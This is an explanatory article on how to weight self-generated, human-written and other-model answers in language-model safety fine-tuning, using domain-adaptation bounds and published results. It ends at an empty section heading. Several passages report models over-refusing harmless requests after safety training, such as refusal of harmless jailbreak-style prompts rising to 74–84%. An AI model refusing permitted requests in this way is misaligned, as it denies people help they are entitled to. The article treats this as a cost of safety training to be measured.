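# How to weight self-generated, human-written and other-model data in safety fine-tuning

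## Which data sources go into safety fine-tuning, and what does a weight do?

Safety fine-tuning is further training given to a language model so that it declines harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Each safety fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with an answer the model should give. Developers can easily reuse prompts from other projects. The answers can come from people, other language models, or the model being trained, and a developer who uses more than one of these sources has to decide how much each should count.

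### One request, three answers

*AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese safety dataset of 1,800 question-answer pairs. In one, a user asks for the most painful way to kill someone, and a contracted annotator wrote the answer that killing is a crime and the assistant cannot help with crimes. This is human-written data, meaning training answers that people composed.

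The same request could go to the model in training or to a frozen copy of it (one whose parameters stay fixed), and the answers are then called self-generated data. Developers usually filter these answers for safety. The model might comply with a harmful request, so in *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) added a short instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They sampled answers from a frozen copy and discarded those that a separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified as unsafe. They then trained the model on the remaining answers, each paired with its original prompt, so that it would learn to refuse without the instruction.

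The developer can also use another model's response to the request, which gives third-party-model data. SafeChain, a public set of long safety-reasoning traces, is a widely used example. Sources disagree about which model generated it. Lee and colleagues name the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, while Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, name a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

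Many datasets mix these origins. An answer's origin depends on who wrote it, regardless of who checked it afterwards. For *SQuARe* (2023), a Korean dataset of sensitive questions, language models wrote both the questions and the responses and people labelled them, so its answers are model-written. Models also wrote the answers in BeaverTails. According to *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), that dataset includes two collections of more than 360,000 comparison pairs each, one that experts ranked for helpfulness and one that they ranked for harmlessness.

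Other cases are harder to classify. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained the base model Llama-3-8B on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Those answers are third-party-model data by definition, though surely closer to the base model's own output than answers from another company's model. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses a guard model to flag the trained model's own unsafe answers, then revises and keeps them, which gave safer results than discarding them. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a base model write its own reasoning but showed it a reference answer, so part of the content came from outside the model.

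The labels therefore indicate only coarsely how likely the model would have been to produce the answer anyway, which is a matter of degree. Lee and colleagues measured this as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity was 1.55 on self-generated safety data and 7.35 on STAR-1, a dataset that a larger model wrote.

Sources also differ in price and in the kind of error they contain. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgement at between one dollar and more than ten, and the cost of one from a model at under a cent. He also passes on a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but have little bias, while model data have less noise but more bias. If that is right, collecting more data will average out people's errors but not a model's.

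### How training uses an answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to raise the probability of given answers. For prompts $x$ with answers $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Every token counts the same. A 600-token reasoning trace therefore adds thirty times as many terms as a 20-token refusal, unless the developer averages within each answer first. Fu and colleagues see a further problem in this uniformity. They compared a model with a copy of itself that had a safety instruction in its prompt, and found that the two disagreed most in the first ten tokens of the response, where the model in effect decides whether to comply. SFT gives those tokens no special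 emphasis.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. For each prompt there is a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\gamma\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ scales the comparison. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The two answers in a DPO pair can come from different sources. For example, a developer can pair a person's answer with the model's own.

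In reinforcement learning, the model being trained samples its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update raises the probability of those that scored well. Other data sources enter through the reward or through demonstrations that the developer adds. Popular variants compare several answers to the same prompt, which only works if their scores differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes sampling eight answers to each harmful prompt and dropping the prompts where all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe.

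Whether data are on-policy is a separate question from which source they come from, though people often confuse the two. On-policy data are sampled from the current model during training. Off-policy data come from anywhere else, including an earlier copy of the same model. Standard reinforcement learning is on-policy. The *ThinkSafe* data are off-policy, even though the model wrote all of them, because a frozen copy generated them once at the start. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since the data become more outdated as the model changes. Fu and colleagues instead use on-policy self-distillation, in which the current model writes the answer and a frozen copy with a safety instruction in its prompt supplies the target probabilities for each token.

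To say how far a source lies from the model, or how far training has moved it, researchers mostly use the KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which they measure in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose there are only two outcomes, refusing and complying. The training data $P$ refuse 90% of the time and the model $Q$ refuses 50% of the time. Then

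$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.368, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.511.$$

The two directions give different values, and the gap can be large. If 99% of the responses in the data are refusals, the values become 0.637 and 1.614. As $P$ approaches certain refusal, the first value stays below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, but the second grows without limit, because $Q$ still complies half the time and $P$ assigns compliance almost no probability.

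The direction of the KL divergence matters for training. Lambert derives the standard result that SFT minimises the divergence from the data to the model, $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$. This heavily penalises the model for assigning very low probability to answers in the data, so even a small batch of such answers can have a large effect on training. Reinforcement learning commonly adds a penalty in the reverse direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{reference})$, which discourages answers that are very unlikely under the reference model.

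### What a weight can mean

A source's weight is usually its share of the training examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned models on a series of ordinary tasks and mixed the same 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 examples, a share of 9%. Copying a source's examples raises its share without new data. Suzuki and colleagues had 1,464 safety pairs for training and about 132,000 general examples, so safety data made up roughly 1% of the mix. With sixteen copies of each pair, safety data made up 15%, and the rate of safety violations fell from 27.4% to 15.3%, while the score for general usefulness hardly changed.

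A weight can also be a multiplier on the loss. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado multiply the loss on their safety examples by $\beta$ and add it to the loss on the task examples. In one condition they set $\beta = 1$ and safety examples make up 9% of the data. Because they average the two losses separately within each batch, the safety examples still count for as much as all the task examples together in any batch that contains both kinds.

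A developer can change a source's influence by resampling the data to change its share or by applying a multiplier to its loss. If a source makes up a fraction $p$ of the data and the developer wants it to act like a fraction $q$, the multiplier is $q/p$. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods give the same loss when each training step uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small random batches, and multipliers then make the updates noisier because examples from a rare source appear infrequently but have a large effect when they do. In the paper's translation experiments, the variance of the gradient norm was 2.25 with multipliers and 0.62 with resampling. Models trained with resampling learned faster but also overfitted sooner. The experiments used no safety data, but the proof holds for any set of sources.

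Filters also change weights, often unintentionally. If half the prompts are harmful, and the safety filter accepts half of the answers to those and all of the answers to the harmless ones, harmful prompts will make up a third of the remaining data.

The order of training can also matter, because a model trained on one source after another tends to keep more of the last. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), training for harmlessness first and helpfulness second gave an average score of 86.25%, and the reverse order gave 82.09%, a gap the paper treats as minor. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried all six orders of their three tasks and found that the loss of safety under plain fine-tuning depended on the order, with much of the variation arising after the final task. Weights can also change during a run, in which case no single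 mixture ratio describes the schedule. Li and colleagues got good results by oversampling scarce languages early and returning to natural proportions later.

### Two ratios

A safety training mixture has at least two proportions that are easy to confuse: the ratio between sources of safety data, such as self-generated and human-written, and the ratio of all safety data to everything else, such as mathematics or ordinary conversation. If a mix contains 1,000 self-generated safety answers and 9,000 general examples, safety data makes up 10% of it. Adding 1,000 human-written safety answers makes the sources equal but also raises the safety share to 18%. If the model then refuses more, the cause could be the human-written answers or the greater amount of safety data. A clean comparison would replace 500 of the self-generated answers with human-written answers to the same prompts, which keeps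 the safety share at 10%.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without changing the number of general examples. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled.

Percentages from different papers also may not be comparable, because "safety data" may or may not include harmless prompts that look dangerous. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's 500 safety examples consist of 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. Counting only the refusals would lower the safety share from 9% to 6%.

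### What makes one mixture better than another

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or jailbreak attempts (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) that get a harmful answer. It depends on the attacks, the judge that classifies the answers, and how one counts successes. Fu and colleagues attacked a safety-trained Qwen3-8B with many human-written jailbreak templates for each of 159 harmful behaviours. On average, 1.4% of attempts succeeded, but at least one template worked for 90.6% of the behaviours, and this second figure is the one that matters to an attacker who keeps trying.

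A model over-refuses when it declines harmless requests, and its over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts it declines. Testers pick harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones because over-refusal shows up there. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on adversarial harmful prompts cut attack success on one benchmark from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but raised refusal of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks from 20–22% to 74–84%.

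The safety tax is the loss of reasoning or other ability that safety training causes. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it, for reasoning, as the drop in performance relative to the same model before safety training. The term comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 blunt refusals, each with a short fixed line of reasoning. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. With 1,000 SafeChain examples instead, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of the answers were still harmful.

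Combining these measures into one score can hide large differences between models. Lee and colleagues report a safety average over three harmfulness benchmarks and one over-refusal benchmark, where lower is better. The untouched Qwen3-1.7B scores 35.27, and the same model after blunt-refusal training scores 35.41. But the untouched model gives harmful answers to about 47% of harmful prompts and refuses 1.2% of harmless ones, while the retrained model gives harmful answers to about 27% of harmful prompts and refuses 61.6% of harmless ones.

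Choosing between data sources can also mean trading safety against general ability. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own reasoning traces and, separately, on traces from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training on its own traces gave an attack success rate of 11.4% and a general ability score of 63.7%, compared with 26.2% and 69.0% for Sonnet's traces. Unless one mixture is best on every measure, ranking them requires deciding how much harmful answers, needless refusals and lost ability each matter, which depends on what the model is for.

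Even with the exchange rate settled, there are many options to test. Three sources varied in steps of ten percentage points allow 66 mixtures, and testing each at five possible safety shares takes 330 training runs, without varying order or loss multipliers. In principle, developers could use bounds from learning theory to calculate weights from the amount of data in each source and its distance from the target distribution, which consists of the prompts the model will receive in use and the answers it should give. Some experiments suggest a cruder rule of favouring self-generated data because it can reduce the safety tax. Can developers derive the weights, or can they only find them by trial and error?

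## How does learning theory choose weights for several sources?

Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory about training a predictor on one kind of data and using it on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) contains its best-known result on weights. The paper covers a learner with a few labelled examples from the target distribution and many from a different source. One of its examples is a spam filter for a new user who has marked only a few messages, supplemented by a large collection from other users. In safety fine-tuning, the target examples might be a small set of real prompts with carefully checked answers, and the source a large set of answers from another model. The theory covers predictors that output 0 or 1, so applying it to language models takes further argument.

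### Sampling error and bias

Suppose the learner has $m$ labelled examples, $m_T$ from the target and $m_S$ from the source, so that the target's share is $\beta = m_T/m$. Write $\epsilon_T(h)$ and $\epsilon_S(h)$ for the error rates of a predictor $h$ on the two distributions, and put a hat on them for the error rates on the training examples. The learner picks the predictor that minimises

$$\hat\epsilon_\alpha(h) = \alpha\,\hat\epsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\epsilon_S(h),$$

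where $\alpha$ is the target weight and $1-\alpha$ the source weight. Setting $\alpha = 1$ ignores the source, and $\alpha = \beta$ counts every example the same. Any other value means loss multipliers of $\alpha/\beta$ for target examples and $(1-\alpha)/(1-\beta)$ for source examples.

Weight on the source creates bias, because the learner is then minimising something other than the target error. To limit the bias, Ben-David and colleagues need a distance between the two distributions. They take any two predictors $h$ and $h'$ from the class $\mathcal{H}$ that the learner can choose from, and compare how often the two disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The distance is twice the largest gap over all pairs:

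$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_{S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\right|.$$

It lies between 0 and 2, and a learner can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. Differences between the inputs that affect no pair of predictors do not count. The distance also ignores labels, so the theory needs a second quantity, $\lambda = \min_{h}[\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_T(h)]$, which is the combined error of the single predictor that does best on both distributions. If the source labels follow a different rule from the target labels, no predictor can satisfy both and $\lambda$ is large. The bias then obeys

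$$|\epsilon_\alpha(h)-\epsilon_T(h)| \le (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda\right).$$

For example, if the distance is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the error measured on source data alone could differ from the target error by up to 0.25. Giving the source half the weight reduces this maximum to 0.125.

Weight on the source also has a benefit, since more data means less sampling error. For a fixed predictor, the probability that the weighted training error misses its true value by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

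$$2\exp\left(\frac{-2m\epsilon^2}{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}\right).$$

Dividing $m$ by the denominator gives the effective sample size. The denominator equals 1 when $\alpha=\beta$ and is larger for every other weight, so weighting examples unequally has the same effect as having less data. With 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples, weighting every example equally gives an effective sample size of 11,000, splitting the weight evenly between the two sets gives about 3,600, and using only the target gives 1,000. The 2007 conference paper *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* had already framed the problem as a trade-off between a large, inaccurate source set and a small, accurate target set.

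Theorem 3 of Ben-David and colleagues puts the two errors together. Let $\hat h$ be the predictor that minimises the weighted training error and $h_T^*$ the best predictor for the target in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon_T(\hat h) \le{}& \epsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha^2}{\beta}+\tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2d\log(2(m+1))+2\log(8/\delta)}{m}}\\ &+ 2(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\tfrac{2d\log(2m')+\log(4/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda\right).\end{aligned}$$

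The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited target data. The second is the sampling error. It grows with $d$, the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that predictors in the class can label in every possible way. The last line is the bias. It contains the distance $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ as measured on $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, an allowance for measuring it on a finite sample, and $\lambda$. (One constant in the last line differs between the paper's main text and its appendix, and the proof supports the appendix's value of 4 inside the logarithm.)

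The theorem's numerical guarantee is very loose. For a class with $d = 1{,}601$, 11,000 equally weighted examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term alone is about 6.8, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues accept this and use the bound to compare weights, hoping that the weight that minimises it will also work well in practice.

### The best target weight

To find that weight, they call the whole bracket in the last line $A$ and replace the second square root and its constant with the rough value $\sqrt{d/m}$. The part of the bound that depends on $\alpha$ becomes

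$$f(\alpha) = 2\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{m_T}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m_S}} + 2(1-\alpha)A.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, and writing $D^2 = d/A^2$, gives the best target weight:

$$\alpha^* = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_T\ge D^2,\\[4pt] \dfrac{m_T}{m_T+m_S}\left(1+\dfrac{m_S}{\sqrt{D^2(m_S+m_T)-m_S m_T}}\right) & \text{if } m_T< D^2.\end{cases}$$

The first factor in the second line is the target's share of the data, and the bracket increases it. If source and target are identical, $A$ is zero, $D^2$ is infinite and the bracket equals 1, so every example counts the same.

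Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the formula with $d=1{,}601$ and $A=0.715$, which makes $D^2$ about 3,130. With 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples, the best target weight is about 0.27, compared with a share of 0.09. Each target example then counts almost four times as much as each source example, and the effective sample size is about 7,800. The same values of $d$ and $A$ give the following weights for other amounts of data:

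| Target examples | Source examples | Target share | Best target weight | Weight of one source example, relative to one target example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 0.231 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 3,200 | any number | varies | 1 | 0 |

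With more than 3,130 target examples, the source gets no weight even if it is infinitely large, because the bias it would add is larger than the remaining sampling error.

Ben-David and colleagues also describe a second threshold, which their own formula does not support. They write that when target examples are few, the source may still be too small to justify using, and the learner should then ignore it. But at $\alpha = 1$ the slope of $f$ is $2(\sqrt{d/m_T}-A)$, which is positive whenever $m_T$ is below $D^2$. Moving a little weight from the target to the source therefore lowers the bound, whatever the size of the source. In the first row of the table, where the source is tiny, the target weight is almost 1 only because nearly all the data come from the target. Each of the ten source examples still counts 43% as much as a target example, more than in any other row.

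The threshold of 3,130 depends heavily on replacing the sampling term with $\sqrt{d/m}$, which drops a factor of 4 and a logarithm. Restoring them, for 11,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, raises $D^2$ from about 3,130 to about a million and lowers the best target weight in the main example from 0.27 to 0.10, barely above the target's share. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to which way a weight should move as data or distance change, but not to the weight's actual value.

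### A test on product reviews

Ben-David and colleagues tested the shape of the bound on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product: apparel, books, DVDs, electronics, and kitchen and housewares. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive reviews (four or five stars) from negative ones (one or two stars). Each review was represented by counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, so the classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601. Apparel was always the target.

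They estimated the distance between two kinds of product by training another linear classifier to tell their unlabelled reviews apart. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no mistakes. If it misclassifies about 10% of the reviews of each kind of product, the estimate is 1.6. This estimate is easy to compute, but it is only a lower limit on the distance, since a better classifier might separate the reviews more cleanly. The theorem requires an upper limit, which is intractable to compute for linear classifiers.

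They also left out $\lambda$ because they judged it negligible for this task, where words of praise and complaint mean much the same in a review of a toaster as in a review of a novel. They point out that estimating $\lambda$ generally takes so many labelled target examples that a learner who had them would not need the source data.

They then varied the distance, the number of target examples and the number of source examples one at a time, and plotted both the approximate bound and the measured test error against $\alpha$. The two sets of curves had a similar, roughly convex shape. More distant sources led to higher error, and more target data moved the best weight towards the target. In every case the $\alpha$ that minimised the bound also gave low test error. However, the curves agree only in shape, and the paper does not report how much accuracy a developer would lose by trusting the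 bound. The test also favours the bound, because the labelling rule barely changes between products.

### Does a distant source deserve no weight at all?

More exact calculations suggest that the cut-off at $D^2$ comes from the way the bound adds up errors. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, work out the true error in a problem simple enough to solve: estimating the mean of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian distribution from $m_T$ target points and $m_S$ points from a source whose mean is a distance $r$ away. With target weight $\alpha$, the expected squared error is

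$$(1-\alpha)^2 r^2 + \left(\frac{\alpha^2}{m_T}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m_S}\right)d.$$

Here the bias enters as a square. A source weight of 0.01 multiplies $r^2$ by only 0.0001, so the first small amount of source data costs almost nothing and still reduces the sampling error. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, bias grows in proportion to the source weight from the start, which is why it can outweigh the benefit immediately. In the Gaussian problem the best source weight is

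$$1-\alpha^* = \frac{d/m_T}{r^2+d/m_S+d/m_T},$$

which is never zero, however far away the source is.

Jain and colleagues use Stein's paradox to explain why adding source data may help even when it contains no information relevant to the target. The paradox is that, in three or more dimensions, pulling an estimated mean towards an arbitrary point by the right amount lowers the expected error. Source data may have a similar effect by keeping the estimate from following noise in the target data. In a simulated regression, adding source data reduced the test error even though the source's coefficients were at right angles to the target's. The benefit depends on a well-chosen weight. With IMDB film reviews as the target and Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the source, the best weighted mixture beat training on either set alone, but pooling the two without weighting could make the error worse as the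 source grew. Jain and colleagues found that a developer can choose a nearly optimal weight by testing several on held-out target data.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, reach the same formula for a much wider family of models. They treat training as estimating $d$ parameters, where the target has true parameters $\theta_0$ and the source $\theta_1$, and measure error by the KL divergence from the true target distribution to the learned one. If a target example counts 1, the best weight for a source example is

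$$w^* = \frac{1}{1+t\,m_S}, \qquad t = \frac{(\theta_1-\theta_0)^{\top}J(\theta_0)(\theta_1-\theta_0)}{d}.$$

The matrix $J$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in each parameter. So $t$ is an average squared distance that counts sensitive parameters more. In the Gaussian case, $t$ equals $r^2/d$, and the weight matches the one given by Jain and colleagues.

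At weight $w^*$, the whole source reduces expected error as much as $w^* m_S = m_S/(1+t\,m_S)$ additional target examples would, and this number never exceeds $1/t$. If $t = 0.001$, a source of 10,000 examples is equivalent to about 909 target examples, and a source of a million is equivalent to 999. The first 10,000 source examples cut the expected error by almost half for a developer with 1,000 target examples, but by less than 1% for a developer with 100,000. A distant source therefore helps less as target data accumulate, but at weight $w^*$ it never becomes harmful.

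Zhang and colleagues derive this for large samples and assume that the two sets of parameters are close, with a gap that shrinks as the target sample grows. Their result is therefore weakest for the very distant sources that a developer might want to exclude. The distance $t$ also depends on $\theta_0$, which training is supposed to find, so their algorithm first trains on target data alone, estimates the weights from the result, and then alternates between updating the model and updating the weights. With ten labelled images per class, it improved average accuracy over strong alternatives by 1.3 percentage points on the DomainNet image benchmark and 1.4 points on the Office-Home one.

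### Several sources

A developer with self-generated, human-written and third-party-model data has at least three weights to set. In Theorem 4, Ben-David and colleagues extend their bound to $N$ sources, where source $j$ makes up a share $\beta_j$ of the data and receives weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights sum to 1:

$$\epsilon_T(\hat h)\le \epsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sqrt{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\alpha_j^2}{\beta_j}\right)\frac{2d\log(2(m+1))+\log(4/\delta)}{m}} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\left(2\lambda_j+d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_j,D_T)\right).$$

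Here $D_j$ is the distribution of source $j$, $D_T$ is the target distribution, and $\lambda_j$ is the lowest combined error that one predictor can reach on the two. (The constants are again those of the proof, which are larger than the ones in the main text.) The sampling term is smallest when each source's weight equals its share, and the bias term is smallest when all the weight goes to the nearest source. Write $A_j = \lambda_j + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_j,D_T)$ for the distance of source $j$. Minimising the bound then gives weights of the form

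$$\alpha_j = c\,\beta_j\max(0,\ \tau - A_j),$$

where the constants $c$ and $\tau$ depend on the amounts of data and on all the distances. The weight of a single example falls in a straight line as its source gets further away, and reaches zero at a distance of $\tau$.

Theorem 4 compares each source with the target separately, so it misses cases where sources compensate for each other. *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three large sources at equal distances from the target, which is an even mixture of the first two. A rule based only on the separate distances gives each source a third of the weight, but the correct weights are half each for the first two and zero for the third. For example, if real users sent a mixture of blunt harmful requests and elaborate jailbreaks, two datasets that each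 covered one kind could both be far from the target but match it when combined.

Ben-David and colleagues handle such cases with another bound, Theorem 5, which measures the distance from the target to the weighted mixture as a whole. It requires a single predictor that does well on both the mixture and the target, and they leave open how to find the weights that minimise the bound. Zhang and colleagues also take combinations of sources into account, by solving a small quadratic optimisation problem for the weights. In this problem, the deviations of two sources partly cancel out if their parameters differ from the target's in opposite directions. With several sources, some weights can be exactly zero.

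### Other distances, and choosing by trial

Much of the later work replaces the distance. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the discrepancy, which works for any loss function $L$ and so covers tasks other than yes-or-no classification:

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(P,Q) = \max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,L(h(x),h'(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,L(h(x),h'(x))\right|.$$

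For classification error, the discrepancy is half the distance that Ben-David and colleagues use, and a learner can likewise estimate it from unlabelled samples. The paper's bound on target error is often tighter than theirs. Suppose the class contains only one predictor, which is wrong on 20% of examples in both source and target. The older bound is 60% plus the discrepancy, because it counts the predictor's error three times, and the newer one is 20% plus the discrepancy. The paper also proposes weighting individual source examples to minimise the discrepancy between the reweighted source and the target inputs.

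Both distances ignore labels. That is a serious gap if two sources answer the same prompts differently, as when one refuses and the other complies. The 2020 paper uses a version that includes them, the largest difference between the losses of any one predictor on the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = \max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\mathcal{L}_P(h)-\mathcal{L}_Q(h)\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_P(h)$ is the expected loss of $h$ on $P$. Estimating this well takes labelled target data. With a rich class of predictors it can take so much that the resulting guarantee is no better than that for training on the target examples alone.

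Mansour and colleagues therefore avoid estimating the distance. Their algorithm trains one model on each of many mixtures of the sources and keeps the model with the lowest loss on the labelled target examples. The search adds roughly $\sqrt{p/m_T}$ to the best mixture's error bound, where $p$ is the number of sources. They prove that in the worst case no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The corresponding term for training on the target examples alone is $\sqrt{d/m_T}$. With three sources, 1,000 target examples and $d = 1{,}601$, the two terms are 0.05 and 1.27, leaving out constants and logarithms. Choosing a mixture of a few sources takes far less target data than training a model, because the learner has only $p$ weights to determine.

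The method may need $(p/\varepsilon)^{p-1}$ training runs to cover all mixtures of $p$ sources to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which is 900 runs for three sources and a tolerance of 0.1. The paper offers two variants that need less computation, one of which adjusts the model and weights together by gradient descent.

The experiments tested the methods on four sets of digit images. Each set served in turn as the target, with 1,280 labelled examples, while the other three were sources with 20,000 each. The benefit of weighting the sources depended on how unusual the target was. For MNIST-M, the hardest of the four, pooling all the data gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 86.3% from the target examples alone. Searching over mixtures gave 87.6%, and the gradient version gave 89.5%. The weights hardly mattered for MNIST, the easiest, where pooling gave 98.6% and searching gave 98.5%.

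### A weight for every example

A single weight per source assumes that all its examples are equally useful, which is unlikely for a dataset with some careless or mislabelled answers. Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, give every example $i$ its own weight $q_i$. When the weights sum to 1 and losses lie between 0 and 1, their basic bound is

$$\mathcal{L}_P(h)\le \sum_{i} q_i\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i) + \bar q\,\mathrm{dis}(P,Q) + 2\mathfrak{R}_q + \|q\|_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

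$P$ is the target, $Q$ the source, $\ell$ the loss on one example and $\bar q$ the total weight on source examples. $\mathrm{dis}(P,Q)$ is the labelled discrepancy without the absolute value, so it counts only predictors that do worse on the target than on the source. $\mathfrak{R}_q$ measures how well the class can fit random noise under these weights. In the last term, $\|q\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $1/\|q\|_2^2$ is the effective sample size. If all source examples share one weight and all target examples another, the effective sample size is the same as before, about 7,800 in the example with 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples. Other reweighting schemes, including importance weighting with bounded weights, are special cases.

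The bound has two advantages over the older ones. First, it does not contain $\lambda$. Awasthi and colleagues point out that a learner cannot estimate $\lambda$ from data and that it can make the older bounds vacuous. Second, they prove that the discrepancy term is unavoidable in general, because for some predictor the target loss exceeds the weighted training loss by about that amount.

The first bound holds only for weights fixed in advance. To let the learner choose weights after seeing the data, Awasthi and colleagues prove a second bound, which adds penalty terms for moving away from a set of reference weights. Their natural reference puts equal weight on every target example and none on the source. If the learner moves a total weight $\bar q$ to the source and keeps the target examples equally weighted, one of the penalty terms is $10\,\bar q$. Since no loss exceeds 1, the bound guarantees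 nothing once the source has more than a tenth of the weight. It does not apply when the source has half the weight or more, so it does not cover the main example, where the source weight is 0.73.

Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm keeps the terms of this bound but replaces the constants with adjustable parameters, which they set by cross-validation on labelled target data. In a simulation where 10% of 1,000 source examples were noise, the algorithm put most of its weight on the clean examples and did well even with few target examples. Using a single weight for the whole source worked poorly until there was plenty of target data. They also used the algorithm to fine-tune pretrained classifiers on a mixture of pretraining and target data. Accuracy on four classes of CIFAR-10 images rose from 90.2% with target data alone to 92.3%, and the score on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments,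 rose from 65.8 to 68.3.

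## Can these bounds be applied to safety data?

The product-review experiment suited the theory unusually well because its target data were easy to collect, its labelling rule barely changed and its classifiers had known complexity. Safety fine-tuning has none of these advantages, and the lack of each one leaves a quantity in the formula for the weights unknown.

### What is the target?

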